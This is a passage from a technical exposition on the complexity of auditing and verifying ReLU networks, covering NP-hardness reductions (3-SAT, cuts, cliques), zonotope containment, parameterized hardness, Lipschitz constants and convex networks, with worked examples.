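Liu's guarantee is also stronger because the copy is close to the original at every input within a chosen radius, not only on average. If the two never differ by more than 0.01 in that region, their maximum values there also differ by at most 0.01, so an auditor could check the copy instead of the original. But the auditor would still have to find the copy's maximum, which the algorithm doesn't do. How closely the layers of trained models follow this formula is also an open empirical question.

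### Reading the weights

An auditor usually has the weights and doesn't need queries. In the triangle-wave network with 400 inputs, all 802 weight vectors are multiples of the secret direction $w$, so the auditor can see $w$ immediately from the weights.

Checking the network is then a one-variable problem, because the output depends only on $t=40\,w\cdot x$. The output is linear between neighbouring folds and zero beyond the outermost ones, so its maximum occurs at one of the 802 folds. The auditor evaluates the network at all of them and finds that the maximum is exactly $1/4$, reached for example at $x=w/160$, where $t=1/4$. This proves that the output never exceeds $1/4$ on any input, including inputs far outside anything a test set would contain.

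Restricting the inputs adds little work. If every coordinate must lie between $-1$ and 1, the product $w\cdot x$ ranges from $-\sum_j|w_j|$ to $\sum_j|w_j|$. The auditor then checks the two endpoints of the corresponding range of $t$ and the folds inside it.

An adversary cannot disguise a network with one hidden layer by adding units in random directions whose effects cancel out. A unit whose fold differs from all the others leaves a kink in the function, so units can cancel exactly only when they share a fold. The auditor can merge all units that share a fold, leaving only the parallel folds of the wave.

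These networks are therefore hard to learn from examples but easy to audit, so hardness of learning doesn't by itself make auditing hard. The lattice proof also cannot be adapted by replacing the learner with an auditor. Its reduction turns CLWE data into labelled examples without writing down the network, because that would require knowing $w$. A learner can work with those examples, but an auditor needs the weights, which the reduction doesn't provide. A proof that auditing is hard has to start from networks that remain difficult to check even when every weight is public.

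## Why checking a property is NP-hard even with the weights in hand

Verification means checking whether every allowed input gives an allowed output. Between 2017 and 2024, four groups of researchers proved versions of this problem hard, even for a verifier who can read all the weights. The last proof shows that the problem is hard even for a network with one hidden layer and a single output, when the only requirement on that output is an upper limit.

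### Writing a formula into a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", each with three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

Their network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable has the value $1-x$. If $\ell_1,\ell_2,\ell_3$ are the three values in a clause, a single ReLU unit can evaluate the clause:

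$$1-[\,1-\ell_1-\ell_2-\ell_3\,]_+$$

This is 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies the whole formula.

But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is $1/2$, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues therefore added one more output per variable to reject intermediate values. It computes

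$$[\varepsilon-x]_++[x-1+\varepsilon]_+$$

for a small $\varepsilon$, and the property requires the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this check never rejects anything. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, the input 0.5 gives 0, which passes. The original construction therefore classifies every formula as satisfiable. Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange gave a repair of their own, which uses

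$$[\tfrac12-x]_++[x-\tfrac12]_+$$

This is the distance between $x$ and $1/2$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, it equals $1/2$ only at the two ends.

The network has one output to check each variable and one for the clauses, so it has one more output than inputs. Froese and colleagues report that in 2018 Weng and colleagues proved hardness for networks with a single output but no limit on the number of layers.

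### One hidden layer and one output

Sälzer and Lange combined the two restrictions by adding the checks and the clauses together. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, their network is

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big([\tfrac12-x_i]_++[x_i-\tfrac12]_+\Big)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}[\,1-\ell_{j1}-\ell_{j2}-\ell_{j3}\,]_+$$

and every input must lie between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most $n/2$, and it reaches $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1. At such an input, every false clause subtracts 1. The output therefore equals $n/2$ somewhere if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

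One of their examples has four variables and three clauses: "A or B or C", "not A or B or not C", and "not B or C or D". The network has 11 hidden units. If B and C are true and the others are false, all three clauses are satisfied and the output is 2, the maximum. If all four variables are false, the first clause fails and the output is 1. The input with $1/2$ everywhere, which made the original check fail, gives an output of 0.

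In 2024, Froese and colleagues nevertheless wrote that hardness for one hidden layer and one output had been open until their own proof. That paper does not cite Sälzer and Lange, although Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, do list them among the earlier hardness results. The two theorems are close, but they make different assumptions:

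| Result | Hidden layers | Outputs | Allowed inputs | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, 2017 | 1 | one more than inputs | each between 0 and 1 | every output falls in a given interval |
| Weng and colleagues, 2018 | unlimited | 1 | specified with the network | specified with the network |
| Sälzer and Lange, 2022 | 1 | 1 | each between 0 and 1 | the output equals $n/2$ |
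| Froese and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | 1 | any fixed set that contains a ball | the output exceeds a fixed limit $t$ |

An auditor would rarely ask whether an output can hit one exact value. But a short calculation turns Sälzer and Lange's question into one about a limit. Suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause has three different variables. Take any allowed input, round each coordinate to 0 or 1, and let $\delta_i$ be the distance that coordinate $i$ moves. The first sum in $N$ is then $n/2-\sum_i\delta_i$. Some clause fails at the rounded input, so before rounding its three values were $\delta_a$, $\delta_b$ and $\delta_c$, and its unit subtracts at least $1-\delta_a-\delta_b-\delta_c$. Adding these together gives

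$$N(x)\;\le\;\frac n2-(\delta_a+\delta_b+\delta_c)-(1-\delta_a-\delta_b-\delta_c)\;=\;\frac n2-1$$

So the output either reaches $n/2$ for some input or never rises above $n/2-1$, and deciding whether it ever exceeds $n/2-\tfrac12$ is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange had therefore nearly settled, for inputs between 0 and 1, the case that Froese and colleagues called open.

Their proof relies on the inputs being bounded, though. The proof extends to any other box by rescaling, but with unbounded inputs, a coordinate of 1.5 and one of 0.5 together contribute as much to the first sum as two proper truth values. Froese and colleagues' main advance was removing this dependence on the input set.

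### From cuts to networks

Froese and colleagues start from a graph whose edges have whole-number weights, some positive and some negative. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The Positive Cut problem is to decide whether any cut has a weight above zero.

To translate a graph with $n$ nodes into a network, we give each node $i$ an input $x_i$ and each edge two ReLU units:

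$$\phi(x)=\sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,\big([x_i-x_j]_++[x_j-x_i]_+\big)$$

At least one of the two brackets is always zero, and their sum is $|x_i-x_j|$, so each edge contributes its weight times the distance between its two inputs. We claim that $\phi$ is positive on some input if and only if the graph has a positive cut.

Suppose first that the graph has a positive cut, with a group $S$ on one side. Let $x_i=1$ for the nodes in $S$ and $x_i=0$ for the rest. An edge inside either group contributes nothing, because its two inputs are equal, and an edge between the groups contributes its weight. The output is therefore the weight of the cut, which is positive.

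The converse takes more work, because most inputs are not lists of zeros and ones. Take any input $x$ and sort its coordinates into $v_1\le v_2\le\dots\le v_n$. Let $S_k$ be the group of $n-k$ nodes that come after position $k$ in this order. The distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$ is the sum of the gaps $v_{k+1}-v_k$ that lie between them, and a gap lies between them exactly when $S_k$ contains one of the two nodes but not the other. Adding up over all edges gives

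$$\phi(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\;w(S_k)$$

where $w(S_k)$ is the weight of the cut between $S_k$ and the other nodes. The gaps are never negative. So if $\phi(x)$ is positive, at least one of the cuts $S_k$ must have positive weight, which completes the proof.

Froese and colleagues express the same step geometrically. They write every input as a conic combination, meaning a sum of nonnegative multiples, of points that represent cuts. If some coordinates are negative, this requires points made of 0 and $-1$ as well as points made of 0 and 1. For example,

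$$(4,-1,1)=1\cdot(0,-1,0)+1\cdot(1,0,1)+3\cdot(1,0,0)$$

Both $(0,-1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ represent the cut between node 2 and the other two nodes. The network is linear on the set of inputs with a given order, so its outputs combine the same way the points do.

### Three nodes and sixty nodes

Take a graph with three nodes and the weights $w_{12}=2$, $w_{13}=-1$ and $w_{23}=-3$. The network is

$$\phi(x)=2\,|x_1-x_2|-|x_1-x_3|-3\,|x_2-x_3|$$

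with two ReLUs for each absolute value. The input $(1,0,0)$ gives $2-1-0=1$, so the network has a positive output. At $(4,-1,1)$, the sorted coordinates are $-1$, 1 and 4. The lower gap has length 2 and separates node 2 from the others, and the upper gap has length 3 and separates node 1. These cuts weigh $-1$ and 1, so the output is $2\cdot(-1)+3\cdot1=1$. Putting the numbers directly into the formula also gives $10-3-6=1$.

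Now change $w_{12}$ to 1. Three nodes allow only three cuts, apart from the trivial one that leaves all nodes on the same side:

| Node on its own | Weight of the cut if $w_{12}=2$ | Weight of the cut if $w_{12}=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2-1=1$ | $1-1=0$ |
| 2 | $2-3=-1$ | $1-3=-2$ |
| 3 | $-1-3=-4$ | $-1-3=-4$ |

After the change, no cut is positive. This proves, with three additions, that the output never exceeds zero on any of the infinitely many inputs.

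A graph with 60 nodes has $2^{59}-1$ cuts, or about $5.8\times10^{17}$. At a billion cuts per second, checking them all would take 18 years, even though the network has only 60 inputs and at most 3,540 hidden units. Checking its linear regions one by one could take far longer. If every pair of nodes has an edge, each ordering of the inputs forms a separate region, and 60 numbers have about $8\times10^{81}$ orderings.

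To prove that Positive Cut is NP-hard, Froese and colleagues start from Densest Cut, which Bonsma and colleagues proved NP-hard in 2010. The task in Densest Cut is to decide, given an ordinary graph and a fraction $a/b$, whether any cut has a density above $a/b$. A cut's density is $e/p$, where $p$ is the number of pairs of nodes on opposite sides and $e$ is the number of those pairs joined by an edge.

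To turn this into Positive Cut, connect every pair of nodes. Give weight $b-a$ to the pairs that had an edge in the original graph and weight $-a$ to the pairs that did not. (Froese and colleagues multiply all these weights by $b$, which makes no difference to the signs.) The weight of a cut is then

$$(b-a)\,e-a\,(p-e)=b\,e-a\,p$$

which is positive exactly when $e/p$ is greater than $a/b$. In a chain of four nodes, for instance, putting the first and third nodes on one side gives four pairs across the cut, three of which have an edge. For the fraction $1/2$, edges get weight 1 and other pairs get weight $-1$, so this cut weighs $3-1=2$ and its density of $3/4$ is indeed above $1/2$.

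Positivity is therefore NP-hard even when the weights are simple. The hidden units in these networks use only the weights 0, 1 and $-1$. In a graph with 60 nodes, at most 900 pairs of nodes cross a cut, so we only need to consider fractions with denominators up to 900, and no output weight has to be larger than 900. For deeper networks with several outputs, Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number.

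### Moving the problem into a small region

So far, the inputs of the cut network can be any real numbers. Auditors often care about a much smaller set of inputs, such as all pictures that differ only slightly from a given one. Froese and colleagues proved that restricting the inputs to such a set doesn't make the worst case easier, as long as the set contains a ball, however small.

The cut network has no biases, so multiplying every input by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c$. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at inputs as close to zero as we like. Now suppose that the allowed set contains a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a point $z$, and that the output must not exceed $t$. We build the shifted network

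$$g(x)=\phi(x-z)+t$$

This network still has one hidden layer, because subtracting $z$ only changes the biases. If $\phi$ is positive at some $x$, we rescale $x$ to length $\varepsilon/2$ and add it to $z$, which gives an allowed input on which $g$ exceeds $t$. Conversely, if $g$ exceeds $t$ at an allowed input $x$, then $\phi$ is positive at $x-z$. So anyone who could verify the limit on this one small set could also solve Positive Cut.

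For the three-node graph with $w_{12}=2$, let $z=(0.2,\,0.7,\,0.4)$, let the allowed inputs be those within 0.002 of $z$, and let the limit be 7. The unit $[x_1-x_2]_+$ becomes $[x_1-x_2+0.5]_+$, and the other units change in the same way. The output at $(0.201,\,0.7,\,0.4)$ is then 7.001, which exceeds the limit by 0.001. Multiplying all three edge weights by 1,000 raises the output at the same input to 8, which exceeds the limit by 1.

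Shrinking the region being checked doesn't make the problem easier. All the folds of the shifted network pass through $z$, so every ball around $z$, however small, contains part of every linear region. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network whose folds all meet at one point, but a worst-case audit has to handle such networks.

### Related properties

The theorem began as a result about surjectivity, the property that a network's outputs cover every real number. A network without biases is surjective if and only if its output is positive for some input and negative for another. Froese and colleagues showed that finding an input with a nonzero output is easy. The remaining problem is whether another input gives an output of the opposite sign, which is positivity for either $\phi$ or $-\phi$. Deciding surjectivity is therefore NP-complete too.

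An auditor can efficiently check whether two networks $f$ and $g$ with one hidden layer each have the same output on every input, but checking whether they always assign the same class is NP-hard. Bollig gives the example of replacing a large network by a smaller one, which is safe if both assign the same class to every relevant input. To check for equal outputs, the auditor can take the difference $f-g$, which also has one hidden layer, merge its units that share a fold, check that all the folds cancel, and then check that the remaining linear function is zero. Deciding whether $f$ ever exceeds $g$ is NP-hard, because it means deciding whether $f-g$ has a positive output. Deciding whether two networks ever disagree on a class, for example "positive" or "not positive", is also NP-hard, because if $g$ always outputs $-1$, the two assign the same class everywhere only if $f$ never gives a positive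 output.

### Proving a violation and proving compliance

A single input is enough to prove a violation. For the cut network, the input identifies the nodes on one side of a positive cut, which takes 60 bits for 60 nodes. Anyone can then check the proof by adding up the weights of the edges across the cut.

For general networks, Katz and colleagues argued that a verifier could guess the input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that even reading the input would take too long if every violating input had exponentially many digits. They fixed the argument by using a different certificate, which lists whether each ReLU unit is on or off. Given these states, the network is a linear formula, and solving a linear program shows whether an allowed input with those states violates the property. Any linear program that has a solution also has one with a moderate number of digits,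 so if any allowed input violates the property, a short one does too.

In 2025, Froese and colleagues gave a certificate for networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer that is much shorter when the network has many units but few inputs. It specifies $d+1$ corners of a linear region, each as a point where $d$ flat sheets meet. The sheets are either folds of the network or sides of a very large box, which the proof adds so that unbounded regions also have enough corners. The average of the corners lies inside the region, so checking the units at that point shows which ones are on in the region. With 10 inputs and 100,000 units, the certificate takes about 1,900 bits, compared with 100,000 bits for a list of whether each unit is on.

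Unless NP equals coNP, no proof system gives every compliant network a short proof of compliance that a computer can check quickly. Suppose one did. Then we could prove that any unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable by translating it into Sälzer and Lange's network and attaching a short proof that the output never exceeds $n/2-\tfrac12$. Every problem in coNP reduces to the unsatisfiability of such formulas, so all of them would have short proofs too, and NP would equal coNP.

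Many compliant networks do have short proofs, however. For the three-node graph with $w_{12}=1$, we don't even have to list the cuts. The distance from $x_1$ to $x_2$ is at most the distance from $x_1$ to $x_3$ plus the distance from $x_3$ to $x_2$, so

$$|x_1-x_2|-|x_1-x_3|-3\,|x_2-x_3|\;\le\;-2\,|x_2-x_3|\;\le\;0$$

But this argument uses a special feature of the weights, and nothing guarantees that a large network has a similar feature.

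The Reluplex solver, which Katz and colleagues built to verify networks, shows the same asymmetry in practice. It searches a tree of cases, splitting at each branching point on whether a unit is on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, only a linear program remains. A solution in any one branch proves a violation, but proving compliance requires ruling out every branch. Splitting on all six units of the three-node network gives 64 branches, and splitting on all 3,540 units of a 60-node network would give more than $10^{1000}$. The solver can often make the tree much smaller by deriving tighter bounds on the units' values, which lets it close branches early. However, the hardness result implies that no such shortcut keeps the tree small for every network, unless NP equals coNP.

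### The same question about shapes

Positivity for networks without biases is also a question about whether one geometric shape fits inside another. The shapes are zonotopes. To make one, take some vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$ and form all the points

$$\lambda_1g_1+\dots+\lambda_mg_m,\qquad 0\le\lambda_i\le1$$

One vector gives a line segment that starts at the origin. Sliding this segment along a second vector sweeps out a parallelogram. In the plane, sliding the parallelogram along a third vector that points in a new direction produces a hexagon.

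The reach of a zonotope in the direction $x$ is the largest value of $x\cdot y$ over all its points $y$. To find it, we can choose each $\lambda_i$ separately. We set $\lambda_i=1$ if $g_i\cdot x$ is positive and $\lambda_i=0$ otherwise, so the reach is

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\,[\,g_i\cdot x\,]_+$$

This is a one-hidden-layer network whose output weights are all 1. For a network with output weights of both signs, we multiply each unit's weight vector by the absolute value of its output weight. The units with positive output weights define a zonotope $Z^+$, and those with negative output weights define $Z^-$. The output at $x$ is the reach of $Z^+$ in the direction $x$ minus the reach of $Z^-$ in that direction. If $Z^+$ lies inside $Z^-$, it cannot reach further in any direction, so the output is never positive. If some point of $Z^+$ lies outside $Z^-$, a hyperplane separates that point from $Z^-$,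 and $Z^+$ reaches further in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane and pointing away from $Z^-$. The network therefore has a positive output for some input if and only if $Z^+$ is not contained in $Z^-$.

We can draw this for the three-node graph. Adding the same number to all three inputs doesn't change the output, so we can fix $x_3=0$ and work in the plane:

$$\phi(x_1,x_2,0)=2\,|x_1-x_2|-|x_1|-3\,|x_2|$$

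The positive term comes from the vectors $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$, so $Z^+$ is the line segment between those two points. The negative terms come from $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$, so $Z^-$ is a rectangle that extends from $-1$ to $1$ horizontally and from $-3$ to $3$ vertically. The segment stays between the rectangle's top and bottom but extends past its left and right sides. In the direction $(1,0)$, the segment reaches 2 and the rectangle reaches 1. The difference, 1, is the network's output on the input $(1,0,0)$.

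Changing $w_{12}$ from 2 to 1 halves the segment's length. It now runs from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$ and fits inside the rectangle, with its ends just touching the sides, so the network has no positive output. The point of contact corresponds to the cut of weight 0 that separates node 1 from the others.

The translation also works in reverse, because any two zonotopes define a network without biases. Froese and colleagues note that Kulmburg and Althoff had already proved zonotope containment coNP-hard in 2021, a year before Sälzer and Lange's paper appeared in its final form. That result implies that positivity is NP-hard for one hidden layer and one output, though the cut reduction proves this more directly.

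Containment is easy to check in the plane, where a zonotope made from $m$ vectors has at most $2m$ corners. $Z^+$ lies inside $Z^-$ if all its corners do, and we can check each corner by using a linear program to find out whether suitable numbers $\lambda_i$ exist. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension. In 60 dimensions, 60 perpendicular vectors produce a box with $2^{60}$ corners, and a single corner outside $Z^-$ is enough to make the network's output positive.

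## What makes verification easier or harder

The cut network is hard to check, but it needs one input for every node of the graph. Networks with only a few inputs are easier to check, though the computation required rises steeply with each added input.

### Networks with few inputs

To audit a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ units, an auditor can list all the cells between the folds and solve a linear program for each to find the largest output on the allowed inputs in that cell. There are at most about $n^d$ cells, and listing them takes about that many steps. With 1,000 units and 3 inputs, there are at most 167 million cells, so at a million cells per second the audit takes less than three minutes. With 10 inputs, there can be about $2.7\times10^{23}$ cells, and auditing that many at the same speed would take more than eight billion years.

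For any fixed $d$ this is polynomial time, but $d$ appears in the exponent of $n$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $\rho(d)\cdot N^{c}$, where $N$ is the length of the problem's description, $\rho$ can be any function, and the exponent $c$ doesn't depend on $d$. The running time of such an algorithm may still grow very quickly with $d$, but for fixed $d$ it grows only as $N^{c}$ when units are added to the network.

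Froese and colleagues found such an algorithm for injectivity, which means that different inputs always produce different outputs in the hidden layer. Injectivity fails if, in some cell, the weight vectors of the active units don't span the input space. The algorithm looks for such a cell by guessing its active units one at a time. Helly's theorem limits the choice to at most $d+1$ candidates for each guess. Each guess adds an independent direction, so there are at most $d$ guesses. The search tree therefore has at most about $(d+1)^d$ branches, or 26 billion when $d = 10$, regardless of the number of units.

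Froese and colleagues asked whether positivity has a similar algorithm, and in their later paper on parameterized hardness they showed, by a reduction from the clique problem, that it almost certainly does not. A clique is a group of nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. Checking every group of $k$ nodes in a graph with $n$ nodes takes about $n^k$ steps, and nobody knows a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding a clique of $k$ nodes. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique translates into it so that the new parameter depends only on $k$. A fixed-parameter algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for clique, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$.

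### Finding a clique with a few inputs

The reduction uses a version of the problem in which every node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has only $k$ inputs, and the value of input $x_c$ selects a node of colour $c$.

We give each node its own whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The sum of two numbers then identifies the pair. For three colours with two nodes each, the red nodes can be 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. Consecutive numbers would not work because, with green nodes 3 and 4 and blue nodes 5 and 6, the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 5) both add up to 9.

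The network is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1:

$$f(x)=\sum_{c}p_c(x_c)+\sum_{r<l}s_{r,l}(x_r+x_l)$$

The function $p_c$ has a spike at the number of each node of colour $c$ and is zero more than $1/8$ away from these numbers. The function $s_{r,l}$ has a spike at the sum for each edge between colours $r$ and $l$ and is zero more than $1/4$ away from these sums. Each spike takes three ReLU units. For example, a spike of $p_c$ centred at zero is $8[t+\tfrac18]_+-16[t]_++8[t-\tfrac18]_+$.

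Three colours give three node terms and three edge terms. If nodes 1, 4 and 13 form a clique, the input $(1,4,13)$ reaches the top of a spike in all six terms, and the output is 6. If the edge between 4 and 13 is missing, there is no spike at 17, so this input gives only 5.

Suppose some input gives an output above 5. No term can exceed 1, so all six must be positive. Each $x_c$ is then within $1/8$ of some node's number, and the sum for each pair of colours is within $1/4$ of the sum for the two selected nodes. The edge term is positive only if an edge joins these nodes, because the sums for all other edges are different whole numbers. The three nodes therefore form a clique. Subtracting 5 gives a network whose output is positive somewhere if and only if a clique exists. For $k$ colours there are $T=k+\binom k2$ terms, and we subtract $T-1$.

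Since the number of inputs equals the size of the clique, a much faster method for networks with few inputs would also find small cliques much faster. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm for positivity has an exponent that grows more slowly than $d$. Listing all the cells is therefore essentially optimal, even for networks without biases. Small, sparse weights don't make the problem easier either, since each hidden unit in this construction has at most two inputs.

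Froese and colleagues do not rule out a running time of $n^{cd}$ for some $c$ below 1, which could be much shorter than $n^d$. With $n = 1{,}000$ units and $d = 10$ inputs, $n^{d/2}$ is $10^{15}$ steps, whereas $n^d$ is $10^{30}$.

### More layers and narrower layers

With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, the same enumeration takes about $n^{hd}$ steps, because the folds of each new layer can cut every existing region into about $n^d$ pieces. For 3 inputs and 1,000 units per layer, the estimate is $10^9$ steps for one hidden layer and $10^{18}$ for two.

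Froese and colleagues proved that positivity for $h$ hidden layers is W[$h$]-hard. Researchers believe that the classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on contain progressively harder problems. Logical circuits define these classes, and the number in brackets limits how many gates with many inputs can follow one another. A deeper network can imitate such a circuit. Its first hidden layer uses spikes, as before, to turn a few input numbers into many truth values, and each later layer computes one level of ANDs or ORs. To compute an OR, the network applies $[T]_+-[T-1]_+$ to the sum $T$ of the truth values, which gives 0 if all of them are 0 and 1 otherwise.

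Depth can also replace input dimension as a source of hardness. A network with a single input and one hidden layer is easy to check because it has at most $n$ folds, so the auditor can evaluate it at each fold and check the slopes at both ends. But if the number of layers is unlimited, positivity is NP-hard even for a single input. The first layers can extract the digits of the input, which then serve as $k$ separate inputs for the rest of the network.

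Those layers are wide, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, preprint, 6 October 2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete when every hidden layer has only four units and the single input lies between 0 and 1. The proof again starts from 3-SAT and encodes an entire assignment of true and false values as one number. Each variable becomes a base-4 digit, 1 if true and 3 if false. For example, true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is $\tfrac14+\tfrac3{16}+\tfrac1{64}=\tfrac{29}{64}$.

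With the digits 1 and 3, valid inputs lie either between $1/4$ and $1/2$ or between $3/4$ and 1, and a network that reads the first digit can change its value in the gap. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the network would have to jump from 0 to 1 at the input $1/2$, and ReLU networks are continuous.

An adversarial input could still be a number that doesn't encode any assignment. Bournez and colleagues exclude such numbers with a block two units wide. When the block is applied $n$ times in a row, it outputs zero only very close to one of the $2^n$ valid encodings. These encodings form a pattern like the early stages of a Cantor set, so the block can reuse the same small function for every digit. One of the four units in each layer carries the resulting error to the end of the network.

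| Hidden layers | Inputs | Units per layer | Worst-case verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | polynomial time |
| 1 | fixed number $d$ | unlimited | polynomial, with an exponent that must grow with $d$ |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | NP-hard |
| unlimited | 1 | 1 | polynomial time |
| unlimited | 1 | 2 or 3 | open |
| unlimited | 1 | 4 | NP-hard |

Deep networks can be hard to check even when every layer has only four units. A single hidden layer of four units has at most 16 on-off patterns, but 100 such layers in a row could have up to $16^{100}$.

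### Approximate maxima and steepest slopes

Estimating the largest output is as hard for an auditor as finding its exact value. Froese and colleagues showed that this holds for estimates to within any multiplicative factor, even with one hidden layer. The clique network has a maximum of 1 if a clique exists and at most 0 if not, so even an estimate that could be off by a factor of a million would show whether a clique exists.

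This result depends on where zero lies. Before the subtraction, the maximum for three colours was 6 in one case and at most 5 in the other, and an estimate within 10% of the maximum could fail to separate them. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all networks, but it doesn't show that every network's maximum is hard to estimate to within a small fraction of the network's range.

Auditors also care about how sensitive a network is to small changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. For a ReLU network, it equals the size of the steepest gradient in any linear region. Computing it exactly for one hidden layer is NP-hard under any of the usual distance measures, and also W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs.

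The proof adds an input $y$ to the clique network and uses it to shift all the other inputs by $Ty$. If there is a clique, there is a point in input space where every term is on the rising side of a spike. Each node spike has slope 8, and each edge spike has slope 4 in each of two shifted inputs, so every term contributes $8T$ to the slope along $y$, and the total is $8T^2$. If there is no clique, at least one term is flat at any given point, and the Lipschitz constant is at most $8T^2-8$. For three colours, the auditor would have to distinguish a Lipschitz constant of 288 from one of at most 280.

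For a network with one hidden layer, we can easily compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the length of each unit's weight vector by the absolute value of its output weight and adding up the products. But this bound ignores cancellation between units. For the triangle-wave network with 802 units, it gives 64,080, while the true constant is 40. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within some factor is hard, because if $f$ is a network with one hidden layer, $[f]_+$ has two, and the Lipschitz constant of $[f]_+$ is zero exactly when $f$ never has a positive output.

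### Comparing a network with a trusted reference

Some exact questions about networks with one hidden layer are easy to answer. For example, the equality test from the previous section checks whether all folds of the difference between two networks cancel. The test requires some care with biases.

Two units share a fold if both the weight vector and the bias of one are the same multiple of those of the other. Take a group of units whose weights and biases are $c_j(w,b)$ for nonzero numbers $c_j$, with output weights $a_j$. When the input crosses their common fold, the gradient changes by

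$$\Big(\sum_j a_j\,|c_j|\Big)\,w$$

so the fold disappears exactly if the sum in brackets is zero. In $2[x-1]_+-[2-2x]_+$, for example, the multiples are 1 and $-2$ and the sum is $2\cdot1-1\cdot2=0$. The function is therefore linear, and it equals $2x-2$.

A test that compared only the weight vectors would give wrong results for some networks with biases. The units in $[x]_+-[x-1]_+$ have the same weight, but their folds are at 0 and 1, and the function rises from 0 to 1 between them. The original proof by Froese and colleagues avoids this problem by considering only networks without biases. Their later paper credits Stargalla and colleagues with handling biases.

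A one-hidden-layer network is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, if and only if the same sums are nonnegative at every fold.

An equality test can find even a tiny alteration. If someone adds the three-unit bump from the first section to a trusted network that has no folds in the same places, three folds fail to cancel, however narrow the bump is. But the test is useful only if the two networks are supposed to be exactly equal. A compressed or retrained copy usually differs slightly everywhere, so the auditor would have to check whether its output ever exceeds the reference network's by more than, say, 0.01. Checking an upper limit on the difference in this way is NP-hard.

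Exact tests also become hard with one more hidden layer. The network $[f]_+$ is zero everywhere if and only if $f$ never has a positive output, so testing whether a network with two hidden layers is zero everywhere is as hard as verifying a network with one. Testing equality with any fixed reference is hard too, since we can add $[f]_+$ to the reference and test whether the sum still equals the reference. Froese and colleagues prove that it is also hard to test for convexity and to decide whether a network with two hidden layers has an equivalent with only one.

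### Positive output weights

Networks without biases whose output weights are all positive are efficiently learnable from Gaussian examples. It would be natural to hope that they are easy to verify as well. The cut network shows otherwise if we give every edge a positive weight:

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{\text{edges } ij}w_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|,\qquad w_{ij}>0$$

Positivity is now trivial, because any input that gives two joined nodes different values produces a positive output. Finding the largest output when every input lies between 0 and 1 is harder. By the formula from the hardness proof for positivity, the output is the sum of the gaps between consecutive sorted inputs, each multiplied by the weight of a cut. The gaps are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, so the output cannot exceed the weight of the heaviest cut. It reaches this weight when the inputs on one side of that cut are 1 and the others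 are 0.

Maximising the network's output is therefore the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard even if all the weights are 1. For example, if five nodes form a ring with edges of weight 1, a trip around the ring must change sides of the cut an even number of times, so no cut can contain all five edges. The heaviest cut has weight 4, so the network's output never exceeds 4 on the unit cube. Nobody knows an efficient way to find this limit for a large irregular graph.

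Learning the same network is very easy. For standard Gaussian inputs and two different nodes $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\phi(x)\,x_ix_j\,]=-\frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt\pi}$$

because every edge other than $ij$ averages to zero. With 60 nodes, the learner estimates 1,770 such averages and has every weight in the network. The triangle-wave network is the reverse case, hard to learn but easy to verify.

Positive weights make approximation easier for these graph networks. If we put each node on a random side, each edge crosses the cut with probability $1/2$, so the average cut has half the total weight and the maximum lies between half the total and the total. A better method, which Goemans and Williamson published in 1995, guarantees a cut with at least about 88% of the maximum weight. For output weights of both signs, the clique network rules out any such guarantee.

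### Input-convex networks

Networks with positive output weights are convex, and so are deeper networks in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Researchers call these input-convex networks. How hard they are to audit depends on whether the limit being checked is an upper or a lower limit.

Checking a lower limit on the final output is easy and takes a single linear program. We replace each unit's output with a variable $z$ that must be at least zero and at least the unit's weighted input, then minimise the final output. Because the later weights are nonnegative, minimising pushes every $z$ down to its unit's true output, so the result is exact.

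Verifying an upper limit on the output of a convex network is hard in general, because maximum cut reduces to it, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs $d$ when the inputs range over a box. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so $2^d$ evaluations are enough. For 10 inputs, that is 1,024 evaluations, regardless of the number of hidden units.

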